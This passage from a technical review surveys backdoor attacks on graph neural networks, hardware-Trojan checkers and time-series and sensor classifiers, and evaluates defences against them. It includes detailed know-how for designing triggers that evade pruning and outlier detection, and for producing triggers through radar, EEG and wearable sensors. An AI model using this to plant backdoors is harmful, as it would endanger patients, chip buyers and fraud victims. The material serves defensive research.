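*PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) presents a trigger for chip designs, where a careless change is easy to detect because it breaks the circuit. Companies buy parts of chips from outside suppliers as code, and a graph neural network can check that code for hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits that leak secrets or cause failures. The checker first converts the code into a graph of how data flows through the circuit. In the attack, whoever trains the checker plants the backdoor, and a dishonest supplier adds both a Trojan and the trigger to a design.

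A random subgraph won't do. When the researchers applied one to a small standard circuit, the result broke basic design rules, such as the rule that only one component may drive a wire. Their trigger instead takes an output signal s and flips all its bits an even number of times:

$$(s\oplus \text{FF})\oplus \text{FF}=s$$

Here ⊕ is exclusive-or and FF is a string of eight ones. In an example from Alrahis and colleagues, an eight-bit adder with 12 flips in a row still gives the right sums, but its graph has many more nodes. They checked that the designs with and without the trigger were equivalent.

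The trigger also had to pass tests for inactive parts of a circuit. Adding a constant and then subtracting it would preserve the sums too, but in the paper's example only one bit in eight of the added signals ever changed, whereas every bit changes with the flips. The trigger sits directly on the output, so deleting it without reconnecting the wires would disconnect the circuit.

The evidence that the attack works is limited. The Trojan experiments had only five to eight test circuits for each of three chip designs, so one circuit changes a success rate by at least 12.5 percentage points. The triggers were 20% to 50% of the size of the original graph. The attack's success rate averaged 83.06% with the smallest triggers and 100% with triggers 30% of the graph's size. But accuracy on clean circuits averaged only 56.67% with the smallest triggers and 78.06% with the largest. Checkers without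 the backdoor had scored 80% to 87.5%, so a customer testing the backdoored model could well have rejected it.

In a second experiment, the attack targeted a network that compares two circuits to detect stolen designs. The reported success rates include pairs of different circuits, which make up 67% of the dataset and which the network should call "no piracy" even without a backdoor. With the smallest trigger and the least poisoning, the success rate was 67.42%, which suggests that the backdoor did almost nothing. The backdoor worked at larger settings. With a trigger of 20% and a poisoning rate of 20%, the network called every triggered pair "no piracy", and its accuracy on clean pairs stayed at 100%.

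Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, used the same trigger but trained a separate network to recognise it. When that network finds the trigger, it overrides the Trojan detector's alarm. With a trigger size of 50%, which they admit is large, every triggered test circuit passed and clean accuracy didn't fall. But a customer who inspected the model's structure would find the extra network.

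The bit flips also disappear when standard design software turns the code into logic gates, because the software removes operations that cancel out. Alrahis and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the finished chip contains the Trojan but no trace of the trigger. As a simple precaution, a company could run the same simplification before it checks a design for Trojans, so that the checker would probably never receive the trigger.

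## Hiding and finding triggers in a graph

OGB-arxiv, a network of computer-science papers, has 169,343 nodes with 128 numerical features each, and nobody reads them one by one. Even someone who did would rarely notice a false label, because people can seldom tell a node's true class from its features and links, whereas anyone can hear that a clip of "left" isn't "off" (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*). A trigger therefore has to pass statistical checks to stay hidden in a graph. Most of the attacks below attach a few trigger nodes to an existing node, the host, and give the host a false label.

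### Similar neighbours

Linked nodes tend to have similar features or labels, a property called homophily. For example, papers mostly cite papers on related subjects. A defender can measure how similar two linked nodes are with the cosine similarity of their feature vectors, the same measure that speaker verification uses to compare voices.

Suppose each paper has six features, which record whether it contains six particular words. The host's features are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and it has three neighbours:

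| Neighbour | Features | Similarity to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Paper A | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.67 |
| Paper B | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.82 |
| Trigger node | (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.29 |

A defender can remove the trigger and keep both papers by cutting every link with a similarity below 0.4, a defence called pruning. In a real graph, pruning also cuts some legitimate links, such as a biology paper's citation of a statistics textbook.

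Pruning works well against the Graph Trojaning Attack, whose generator doesn't account for how similar a trigger is to its host. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, 2026) compared each node with the combined features of its neighbours in graphs poisoned by this attack. On the Cora citation network, the average similarity was 0.18 for clean nodes and −0.12 for trigger nodes. Cora's features only record which words a paper contains, so two real papers can't have a negative similarity. The triggers therefore contained values that no paper could have, unless Pan and Chen's software had shifted the features first.

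### Resembling the host, then the whole graph

The attack in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, known as UGBA, penalises its trigger generator when a trigger node differs too much from its host. In the example, a trigger with features (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0.67 and survives pruning. To choose its hosts, UGBA sorts the graph's nodes into clusters and poisons representative ones, so that a few examples cover much of the graph's variety.

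Cosine similarity does not change when all of a node's features are scaled up by the same factor. If the attacker changes the trigger to (10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 10), its similarity to the host is still 0.67, but its features count ten times as much when the network averages the host's neighbours. Outlier detection can catch a node like this. The defender trains a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and links into a few numbers and then rebuilds them. It learns to rebuild common patterns well, so a large error suggests an unusual node. The defender then disconnects the nodes with the largest errors.

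DPGBA, a distribution-preserving attack from 2024, is designed to evade outlier detection. It trains one network to distinguish trigger nodes from real ones, while the trigger generator learns to make nodes that this network classifies as real and that still change the host node's predicted label. The resulting triggers look typical of the graph as a whole.

Pan and Chen tested these attacks and defences on four graphs: Cora, PubMed (medical papers), OGB-arxiv and Flickr (89,250 photos). They poisoned 40 nodes in Cora, 160 each in PubMed and Flickr, and 565 in OGB-arxiv. Each added trigger had three nodes. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four graphs. It also includes SPEAR, an attack that changes only a node's features, and two newer defences, RIGBD and CoGBD.

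| Attack | No defence | Pruning | Outlier detection | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Trojaning Attack | 97.5% | 10.6% | 24.9% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| UGBA | 99.3% | 97.3% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| DPGBA | 98.1% | 38.3% | 97.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| SPEAR | 96.7% | 97.4% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 1.8% |

UGBA was designed to evade pruning and DPGBA to evade outlier detection, and each defeated its intended defence but not the other. DPGBA's triggers resemble nodes somewhere in the graph, but not necessarily the nodes they are attached to, so pruning removed most of them on OGB-arxiv and the attack's success rate fell to 0.16%. On Flickr, however, the success rate stayed at 91.67% after pruning. Combining pruning with outlier detection would be an obvious and easy defence, but none of the recent studies discussed here tested it.

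### Dropping links at random

RIGBD, a defence from 2025, examines the hosts instead of the triggers. It runs the classifier many times, dropping random links each time, and looks for nodes whose predictions vary a lot. If one link connects the trigger to its host and each link has a 50% chance of being dropped, the host should return to its true class in about half the runs. A clean node with several neighbours of its own class usually keeps its label. RIGBD then trains the classifier to be less confident in the target label on the suspected hosts.

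Extra links weaken this signal. Yang and colleagues found that DPGBA learned to attach its triggers with one link on Cora but with three on OGB-arxiv. If any one of those three links can change the label by itself, the host returns to its true class in only one run in eight.

Published results for RIGBD vary widely. The table shows how often DPGBA succeeded against it in three studies, including Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, with the number of poisoned nodes in brackets.

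| Graph | Yang and colleagues | Pan and Chen | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.48% (10) | 12.40% (40) | 0.47% (about 135) |
| PubMed | 95.88% (40) | 1.61% (160) | 1.81% (about 990) |
| Flickr | 85.66% (160) | 9.81% (160) | 0.00% (about 4,460) |
| OGB-arxiv | 61.48% (565) | 0.02% (565) | 0.74% (about 5,080) |

Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to attacks that poisoned few nodes. In one test of UGBA, reducing the poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and changing one other setting raised the success rate against RIGBD from 0.44% to 92.44%. But attack size can't explain the results on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where they poisoned the same number of nodes as Pan and Chen. Differences in tuning or implementation seem more likely. The researchers in all three studies were promoting a competing defence, so their figures for RIGBD need independent confirmation.

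### A mixture of experts

Feng and colleagues used a mixture of experts, a model that contains many small networks and a router that chooses a few of them for each input. They first trained an ordinary version with 48 experts on OGB-arxiv poisoned by UGBA. The backdoor worked less than 20% of the time on about a fifth of the experts, but the router seldom chose those experts.

During training, their defence, RGMoE, estimates how much each neighbour contributes to each expert's output and penalises experts that rely on the same neighbours. Since trigger nodes are neighbours too, some experts should learn to give them little weight. RGMoE then retrains the router on nodes where the experts' disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the average. For these nodes, the router learns from the average of all the experts' predictions instead of the training label, which may be false.

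With 48 experts, eight of them active for each node, RGMoE reduced the success rates of the Graph Trojaning Attack, UGBA and DPGBA from 89.63–100% to at most 3.24%. Clean accuracy mostly matched or exceeded an undefended network's. (One figure is uncertain because the paper gives both 89.68% and 85.68% for the same test on Cora.) With only 12 experts, the backdoor still worked more than 25% of the time on three of the four graphs.

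Feng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the nodes in three graphs and 3% in OGB-arxiv, far more than the other two studies. A large attack gives the router many examples of disagreement to learn from, so a smaller one might be harder to stop. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence, or a trigger in the host's own features. Every expert receives those features, so relying on different neighbours may not help against such a trigger.

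### Influence inside and outside the trigger

PRAETORIAN, the defence by Yang and colleagues, starts from the idea that a trigger must influence its host strongly enough to change the label. Suppose a trigger has two nodes. One of them alone raises the host's score for the target class by 0.2, the other alone raises it by 0.1, and both together raise it by 0.9. The individual effects account for 0.3, and the remaining 0.6 comes from the combination. In general,

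$$\Delta=\Delta_{\text{individual}}+\Delta_{\text{joint}}$$

so if the total has a size of at least Θ, one of the two parts must have a size of at least Θ/2.

The result that Yang and colleagues present as a theoretical guarantee holds for anything split into two parts, so it doesn't show that a trigger's influence is abnormal. A paper with only one citation link may depend just as heavily on its neighbour. The evidence for PRAETORIAN therefore comes from the experiments.

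Calculating the two parts exactly would mean testing every subset of the trigger, so PRAETORIAN uses simpler scores. For the external-influence score, it blanks out a node's features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change. For the internal-correlation score, it hides a node's features and asks an autoencoder to guess them from the surrounding nodes. The score is

$$S_{\text{int}}=\frac{1}{(1-\cos(x,x'))^{3}}$$

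where x is the node's real features, x′ is the guess and cos is their cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and 0.9 gives 1,000. Trigger nodes tend to score high because similar patterns recur at many hosts and the autoencoder memorises them.

Outlier detection, by contrast, flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct. Both approaches can work because PRAETORIAN hides the node's own features, and a trigger node may be unlike the rest of the graph but easy to predict from the other nodes in the same trigger.

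PRAETORIAN combines the scores and passes them along the links, so that high-scoring triggers raise the scores of their hosts. It then looks for a gap in the scores that separates a small group of suspicious nodes from the rest, and does nothing if there is no such group. Otherwise, it removes the suspicious nodes from ordinary training and adds a loss that trains the classifier not to give them the target label.

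The added loss was essential. When Yang and colleagues only deleted the suspected nodes and retrained, the attack still succeeded 66.07% of the time on average. The 9% of trigger nodes that the scores missed may have preserved the backdoor, or the triggers may also mislead clean classifiers. Testing the same triggers on a model trained without poison would help to distinguish these explanations.

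The full defence reduced the average success rate of four attacks on four graphs from 85.01% to 0.55%, with a maximum of 3.67%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.83%, compared with 69.45% for models trained on clean graphs. The defence needed both its internal and external scores. On OGB-arxiv, the Graph Trojaning Attack succeeded 95.99% of the time when the defence used only the internal score, and DPGBA succeeded 92.65% of the time when it used only the external score. Calculating the scores on that graph took about 26 minutes.

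### Does the attacker face a dilemma?

Yang and colleagues claim that an attacker who knows about PRAETORIAN must accept either a low success rate or conspicuous triggers. Unlike the other two studies, theirs includes tests of informed attackers:

| Attack | Success before the defence | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| DPGBA with one-node triggers on ten hosts that already belong to the target class | 53.74% | 18.09% |
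| UGBA with the same restrictions | 92.18% | 6.76% |
| DPGBA with triggers optimised against a copy of PRAETORIAN | 98.09% | 0.00% |
| Random subgraph, weaker in training than in use | 72.91–91.24% | 0% |
| DPGBA and UGBA with several target labels | 90.4%, 96.0% | 0.0%, 2.2% |

The one-node attacks are hard to detect because a single node has no internal pattern and the hosts keep their correct labels. The 18.09% success rate was the best result for an attacker who used few hosts and small triggers. That rate could be enough for someone who has ten fraudulent accounts and needs only one to pass as honest. If the results were independent, at least one would pass about 86% of the time.

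The attack that copied PRAETORIAN also damaged the classifier, and the defence did not repair it. Clean accuracy was only 71.56% before the defence and fell to 68.07% after it, so an attacker who only wanted to lower accuracy would have succeeded.

The evidence for conspicuous triggers comes from a different attack. Yang and colleagues attached random subgraphs to hosts of the target class and added noise to the trigger features, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features. On Cora, the attack needed at least 80 hosts or very large triggers to reach an 80% success rate, and clean accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points on average. The abstract presents this loss as if it applied generally. On PubMed, the attack needed about 640 hosts or triggers of about 50 nodes to reach 80%, but the reported loss of accuracy was only "at least 2%", which an owner might well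 overlook. In the same study, RIGBD lowered accuracy on PubMed by more than five points.

Yang and colleagues reply that counting links would expose such large attacks. Their argument is convincing for a 50-node trigger that links every node to its host, because the average PubMed paper has between four and five links. It is less convincing for hundreds of hosts that each gain a few links. The noise is also a poor disguise, because a simple check for out-of-range features would find it. The attacks they tried do face this dilemma, but a more careful attacker might avoid both outcomes.

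### Triggers in the features

Attacks such as SPEAR change a node's features without adding links, so neither pruning links nor dropping them at random, as RIGBD does, can remove the trigger. SPEAR changes ten of a node's 500 features on PubMed and five of 128 on OGB-arxiv. CoGBD, a defence by Pan and Chen, is meant to catch both feature triggers and added nodes. It relies on the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, which they call feature-based homophily.

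On OGB-arxiv, this similarity averaged 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for SPEAR's hosts, a difference that almost any check would detect. But on Flickr the averages were 0.32 and 0.31. UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv averaged 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the clean nodes in that graph. A simple threshold on similarity would miss many of these nodes.

CoGBD therefore trains a network to rebuild each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, and to make the rebuilt neighbourhood match the node itself. It adds up the three errors and by default flags the 3% of nodes with the largest totals. If a flagged node has no label, CoGBD treats it as a possible trigger and cuts its links. If it has one, CoGBD treats it as a possible host and trains the classifier against that label:

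$$\sum_{i\in L} w_i\,\ell_i-\lambda\sum_{i\in S} w'_i\,\ell_i$$

Here L is the set of labelled nodes, S is the set of suspected hosts, and ℓ_i is the loss on node i's given label. The weights w fall as suspicion grows, and the weights w′ rise. (The printed formula for suspicion has the wrong sign and would give the most unusual nodes the lowest values.)

The weights are needed because most flagged nodes can be clean. In Flickr, 3% of the nodes is more than 2,000, while SPEAR poisoned 160, so if 3% are flagged, over nine in ten of those must be clean. On OGB-arxiv, removing the weights lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 to 4.6 points.

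In the main tests, the highest attack success rate against CoGBD was 7.27%, for SPEAR on PubMed, and the defense lowered clean accuracy by no more than one point compared with the undefended network. When 113 to 1,017 nodes were poisoned in OGB-arxiv, no attack succeeded more than 6.10% of the time.

A defender still has to choose how many nodes to flag without knowing how many are poisoned. When Pan and Chen flagged 10% of the nodes in OGB-arxiv, the Graph Trojaning Attack's success rate rose to 24.37%. To reach their published detection rates on Cora, they would have had to flag at least 4% of nodes, so they apparently didn't always use the default. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and might design triggers to match the host's entire neighbourhood.

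### When neighbours differ

In some graphs, genuine links often join dissimilar nodes. A fraudster's account, for example, may deal mostly with honest customers' accounts. Pruning would cut many genuine links in such a graph, and dropping links at random might change the predictions for many clean nodes. PRAETORIAN may work better, because its autoencoder can learn that one kind of account usually has neighbours of another kind.

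CoGBD depends more directly on homophily. Pan and Chen offer a proof that every effective attack makes poisoned nodes less similar to their neighbours than clean nodes are. But the proof assumes that clean nodes are at least as similar to their neighbours as the average node is. For added trigger nodes, it also assumes the drop in similarity it is meant to establish. The proof therefore doesn't show that the result holds for graphs with low homophily.

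All three studies used the same four graphs, and none chose a graph for its low homophily. Flickr probably has the lowest homophily of the four, because its links join photos that share a location, a gallery or a commenter, and such photos needn't show the same subject. All three defences reduced the success rates of the attacks on Flickr to 0.02% or less.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. When Pan and Chen used CoGBD with a graph attention network, clean accuracy on Flickr was exactly 40.35% under all four attacks, which suggests that the model gave every photo the same label. Every attack fails against such a model if that label isn't the attacker's target, but the model is useless as a classifier. The defended models in the main tests scored only about 42% to 46%, so they may not have learned much more. A payment network with known fraudsters would be a better test if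 the classifier worked well on it before the attack.

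## Backdoors in time-series and sensor classifiers

A time-series classifier assigns one label to a sequence of measurements taken over time. For a heartbeat, the measurements are voltages from electrodes on the skin, and the label is "normal" or a type of irregular beat. For a gesture, the measurements are accelerations in three directions, recorded by an accelerometer in a phone or wristband.

A radar classifier needs more preparation. The radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to find how far away each surface is. If a surface moves towards the radar at speed v, the frequency of its echo rises by

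$$\Delta f=\frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 4 millimetres, a hand moving at 1 metre per second raises the frequency by 500 Hz. The classifier receives the distances and speeds over a few seconds and decides whether the person is, say, walking, waving or falling.

### Few viewers and few values

Hardly anyone can recognise a gesture from a plot of accelerometer readings, so a false label in the training data is hard to notice. Heartbeats are an exception because cardiologists read them professionally. People can also see that a curve looks odd without knowing what it means. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025), which studies attacks on models without backdoors, argues that viewers easily spot altered series because the changes to the curve are distinct.

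A trigger is harder to hide in a short series. A heartbeat in ECG5000, a common test set, has 140 values, while a one-second speech clip has 16,000. Altering 5% of the heartbeat changes only seven values, which gives the network little to learn from but can still leave a visible spike. In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) say this is why triggers borrowed from images do badly. They tested one that set the first 5% of each series alternately to its highest and lowest values. With 10% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded only 42.5% to 62.4% of the time.

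A fixed trigger shape can work much better in a longer recording. *SoK* (2024), a study of security risks in healthcare AI, used a short cosine wave as the trigger in heart recordings from an AliveCor device, which takes 300 readings a second. The target label was atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, so the backdoor would cause false alarms. The wave covered 2% of the recording, or 180 values if the recording lasts 30 seconds, which is more than a whole heartbeat in ECG5000. The attack succeeded 97.67% of the time with 5% of the training data poisoned, but never with 1% poisoned.

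### Altering a published heartbeat model

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who alters a published model that others will fine-tune, without having the original training data. The attacker optimises a short segment of signal to serve as the trigger, without fixing its shape in advance. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors in pretrained time-series classifiers to this attack, which it calls BackTransfer, but describes the trigger more simply, as a triangular wave.

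The attacker first chooses which neurons will carry the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data barely changes neurons that are seldom active on such data, but pruning removes the least active ones. The attack therefore uses neurons between these extremes. It then adjusts the trigger to minimise

$$0.7\sum_j\big(v_j-a_j\big)^2+0.3\,\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|r(x_i)-x_i\big\|^2$$

where a_j is the activity of a chosen neuron, v_j is the activity the attacker wants, and r(x_i) is an autoencoder's reconstruction of the triggered input x_i. The second term helps the trigger pass a defence that rejects inputs the autoencoder can't rebuild.

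To replace the missing training data, the attacker averages some public recordings and adjusts the result until the model assigns it to a given class with almost complete confidence. The attacker repeats this for every class, then retrains part of the model on these artificial examples, with and without the trigger.

Wang, Nepal and colleagues tested the attack on 100,389 heartbeats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, turning each beat into an image for the network. The target label was "normal", so the backdoor would hide disease. On most of the data, the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time against one network and 94.7% against a second. On a separate fifth of the data, the rates were 98.4% and 99.8%. The second network's clean accuracy was 78.2%. The abstract gives 97.2%, which is apparently the share of its original accuracy that the network kept.

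In tests on the second network, the extra steps helped the attack survive defences. The full attack had a reported success rate of 93.3% when an autoencoder screened the inputs, compared with 45.4% when the attacker left out the reconstruction term. Against pruning and fine-tuning, the reported rate was again 93.3%, compared with 38.2% when the attacker hadn't prepared the model for pruning. An identical result under two different defences is surprising, so it may be one measurement used twice.

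### Searching for a trigger

*Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022) introduced TimeTrojan, which treats trigger design as a constrained optimisation problem with several aims. According to Xiang and colleagues, it uses gradients to find the moments in a series that most affect the target label, then chooses the trigger's values by differential evolution, which combines candidate triggers into new ones and keeps those that work better. On six classifiers and six datasets, TimeTrojan's success rate was 100% in most cases, reportedly with no effect on clean accuracy.

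The search takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues instead train a generator, a second network g that produces a different trigger for each series x. The altered series is

$$G(x)=x+\operatorname{clip}\big(g(x),\ \pm 0.1\,(x_{\max}-x_{\min})\big)$$

The clipping prevents any value from moving by more than a tenth of the series' range. If a heartbeat varies between −0.5 and 1.5 millivolts, the limit is 0.2 millivolts.

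The attacker first trains the classifier on clean data for 20 passes. In each later pass, the attacker adjusts the generator so that the classifier gives triggered series the target label, makes new poisoned examples, and trains the classifier on these and the clean data. The generator and the classifier adapt to each other. Jiang and colleagues call this a generative adversarial network, but their algorithm has no network that classifies series as real or generated, and only the clipping keeps the trigger small.

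In the first version, the attacker publishes the classifier from this procedure. In the second, the attacker keeps only the generator and uses it to poison 10% of the data on which a victim trains a new classifier. Jiang and colleagues tested both on 13 datasets. These are attack success rates for one of their three networks:

| Dataset | Values per series | Classes | Accuracy of clean model | Fixed pattern | Generator, attacker controls training | Generator, data only | Universal generator, data only |
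|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | 140 | 5 | 94.6% | 56.1% | 100% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| Household devices | 96 | 7 | 72.3% | 47.1% | 100% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Gestures (UWave) | 3 × 315 | 8 | 93.4% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 69.4% |
| Kicks and punches | 62 × 274–841 | 2 | 54.0% | 55.1% | 98.4% | 77.1% | 79.7% |

Across tests, clean accuracy fell by about 2.4 points when the attacker controlled training and by about 5 points when the attacker supplied only data. The model's owner could notice the larger loss. The last row of the table is weak evidence because the clean model barely beat guessing and the dataset has only 26 recordings.

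The universal generator is a single network for any kind of series. Jiang and colleagues trained it on ten datasets, picking a random dataset and target class in each round. They then used it to poison the main experiment's 13 datasets, none of which it had trained on. Its success rate ranged from 68.6% to 92.0%, within four points of the generators built for each dataset. This is good evidence that the victims' models learned a backdoor, because the attacker never optimised these triggers on the victims' data.

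### Defences against the generator

Jiang and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons that most disrupt the model's predictions when slightly perturbed. None lowered the generator's success rate by ten percentage points or more.

The paper's claim that success rates stayed above 80% can't be true for every dataset, because the data-only attack on gestures started at 72.5% and fell to 64.4% after adversarial neuron pruning. The results for the fixed pattern are also odd. On a two-class earthquake dataset, two of the defences lowered its success rate to exactly 0%, although the classifier still got about a third of clean recordings wrong. The model would have had to make all its mistakes on the same class.

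Some of the same researchers later developed E2ABL, a defence used during training. Xiang and colleagues say it adds a second output to the network to detect likely poisoned examples and correct their labels.

### Matching the network's frequencies

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, reran the attack and found the generator much less effective, with an average success rate below 50% on gestures and on every other dataset but one. They chose the target labels at random, whereas Jiang and colleagues always used the first class. This difference may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

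Their own explanation is that the triggers change the wrong frequencies. To find out which frequencies matter to a network f, they add a small wave of each frequency k to every series and measure how much the loss rises. In essence, they compute

$$H(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(f(x_i+\varepsilon u_k),y_i\big)-L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\Big]$$

where u_k is the wave, ε is its size and y_i is the correct label. Recurrent networks were most sensitive to slow waves. Convolutional and attention-based networks were more sensitive to faster ones. On a recurrent network, all three earlier attacks that Huang and colleagues examined put most of their change into frequencies that had little effect.

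The FreqBack attack measures how sensitive the network is to different frequencies, shapes the trigger to match, fine-tunes the network on the poisoned data and repeats the process. The attacker has to control training. Across five networks and eight datasets, the average success rate was above 90%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points. Three of the researchers had also worked on TimeTrojan, an earlier attack that they criticise as too slow.

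A high loss shows only that a wave confuses the network, but the results suggest that the network can learn such a wave as a trigger. They also raise a problem for an attacker who supplies only data, because a trigger matched to one type of network may work poorly on another.

### Working without the training data

In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker can alter a stored model but knows nothing about its training data. BackTransfer works under the same constraint and builds its examples from related public recordings, whereas TrojanTime can start from any set of time series, even an unrelated one.

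The attacker first stretches or shortens these series to fit the model. For each series and each class, a program then changes the values in 50 small steps until the model assigns the series to that class. Wine measurements can therefore stand in for every class of a heartbeat model, even though none of the altered series looks like a heartbeat. The attacker then adds the trigger to copies of the altered series to make the poisoned set.

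Training on both sets could make the model forget its real task. To prevent this, the attacker records the scores z(x) that the original model gives each substitute series x, before it turns them into probabilities, and minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_x\big\|f_\theta(x)-z(x)\big\|^2+\frac1N\sum_x L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y_t\big)$$

where f_θ gives the altered model's scores, T adds the trigger and y_t is the target label. The first term keeps the scores close to the original ones. The attacker also freezes the layers that rescale data according to its average and spread, because the substitute series would give them false values.

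Both measures helped. On ECG5000, leaving the rescaling layers free reduced the attack's success rate on one network from 100% to 19.6%. On a dataset of coffee measurements, dropping the first term reduced the same network's clean accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%.

Dong, Sun and colleagues tested five simple triggers on four networks and eight datasets. With the fixed pattern, the average success rate was 86.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. The individual results vary far more than these averages suggest:

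| Network and dataset | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime, ECG5000 | 94.2% | 93.9% | 100% |
| LSTMFCN, ECG5000 | 94.2% | 94.5% | 72.1% |
| TCN, TwoPatterns | 100% | 99.8% | 10.0% |
| MACNN, TwoPatterns | 100% | 25.9% | 100% |
| MACNN, Coffee | 100% | 53.6% | 100% |

The last two models had probably begun to give every series the target label. Such a model always scores a 100% attack success rate, but it is broken rather than backdoored. At least eight of the 32 tests with this trigger fit the same pattern. The attack is also unstable. For one network on the coffee data, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 100% in one table and 46.4% in another, apparently for the same settings.

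It is also unclear which trigger works best. Jiang and colleagues found that a faint repeating pattern modelled on mains hum worked better than the fixed pattern, with success rates of 64.3% to 80.6%. Dong, Sun and colleagues copied these trigger types and found that the fixed pattern worked better, with their hum averaging 66% to 67%. They say that faster hum worked better and take this as a sign that frequency matters, but the success rate for the fastest hum was only 1.3 percentage points higher than for the slowest.

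TrojanTime also proposes a defence, which picks out the 5% of examples that cause the strongest activity in the network's later layers, then trains the model to stop giving them their current labels. On ECG5000, this reduced the attack's average success rate from 74.9% to 15.1% with almost no loss of accuracy, but on the coffee data, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 54.2%. A victim of TrojanTime might not be able to use the defence, because it needs triggered examples and the attacker alters the model without leaving poisoned data behind.

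### Getting a trigger through a sensor

The generator, BackTransfer and TrojanTime experiments all added triggers to existing sensor recordings. An attacker who can't edit the recordings has to change what the sensor measures.

A brain-computer interface classifies electroencephalograms (EEG), which are voltages from electrodes on the scalp. *Active Poisoning* (2024) looks for the training recordings that are most useful to poison. With 5% poisoned, choosing recordings this way usually gave a higher success rate than choosing them at random. The original trigger was a pulse that repeats every second. A sine wave, a sawtooth wave and an irregular pulse generally worked even better, so the paper advises attackers to pick whichever is easiest to generate and reproduce.

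To produce such a wave on a working headset, an attacker would have to tamper with the headset or induce a voltage in its wires from nearby. EEG signals are only millionths of a volt, so weak interference could be enough. But EEG equipment commonly filters out slow drift, which might weaken a wave that repeats once a second, and smooths fast changes, which would round off a sharp pulse. As with sounds played in a room, the poisoned examples should also include the wave starting at many different points.

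Other sensors would require other methods. The table follows from how the sensors work and doesn't report the results of attacks.

| Classifier | How an attacker could produce a trigger | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from millimetre-wave radar | Wear a metal reflector, which adds a strong echo | Turning away, or the body blocking the reflector |
| Activity from Wi-Fi signals | Move a reflector, or transmit near the receiver | Moved furniture or other people |
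| Motion from a wearable device | Make a chosen movement, or attach a small vibrating motor | A loose strap, or filtering in the device |
| Type or source of a radio signal | Add a pattern to one's own transmission | Echoes, noise and drift between the two radios' clocks |

The sensor's resolution limits what a trigger can look like. A radar with bandwidth B can separate the echoes of two objects only if their distances from the radar differ by at least c/(2B), where c is the speed of light. With a bandwidth of 4 gigahertz, that is 3.75 centimetres. The echo from a reflector worn flat on the chest would therefore merge with the chest's echo, and the classifier would receive one stronger echo instead of two.

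As with ultrasound, sampling affects how a physical trigger appears in the data. If a wristband takes 50 readings a second without first filtering out high frequencies, a motor vibrating 120 times a second will appear as a 20 Hz wave. An attacker who designs this trigger in a data file therefore has to use the 20 Hz wave.

Network traffic is an easier case for attackers because they control their own packets. Xiang and colleagues describe BPoET, an attack on encrypted-traffic classifiers that uses packet padding as the trigger. This trigger does not pass through a sensor before reaching the model, although equipment along the route could still change the packets' timing.

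### Plots, distances and detectors

Jiang and colleagues say that human inspectors can't detect their triggers. They support this with plots in which the original and altered curves nearly overlap, but they report no test with human viewers. A smooth change is even harder to notice without the original curve beside it, but a spike would stand out either way.

They also measure the trigger's size by its root mean square, as a share of the series' range:

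$$\text{RMS}=\frac{1}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t^2}$$

where δ_t is the change at step t and T is the number of steps. The generator's triggers averaged 2.1%, compared with 10% for the mains hum. The measure is a poor guide to what people notice, though. Moving a single value in a 140-value heartbeat by a quarter of the range also gives an RMS of 2.1%, and leaves an obvious spike. (The generator's 10% limit rules this out.) Raising the whole trace by 5% of its range gives a higher RMS, yet heart traces often drift by themselves as people breathe.

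An anomaly detector instead tests whether a series departs from patterns in clean data. If the 93.3% figure for BackTransfer is reliable, the difference between it and 45.4% shows how much an attacker can gain by preparing for such a detector. A defender whose autoencoder differed from the attacker's might do better.

An attacker can also evade a detector by choosing which positions in a series to alter. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, attacked models without backdoors by altering only influential positions. For one network classifying gestures, this cut the detection rate from 90.9% to 6.8%. However, the attack succeeded only 27.3% of the time, and a backdoor trigger must be strong enough for the network to learn, so it might not evade detection so easily. In forecasting, Xiang and colleagues report that two anomaly detectors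 mostly did little better than chance at detecting their triggers.

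## Backdoors in forecasting models

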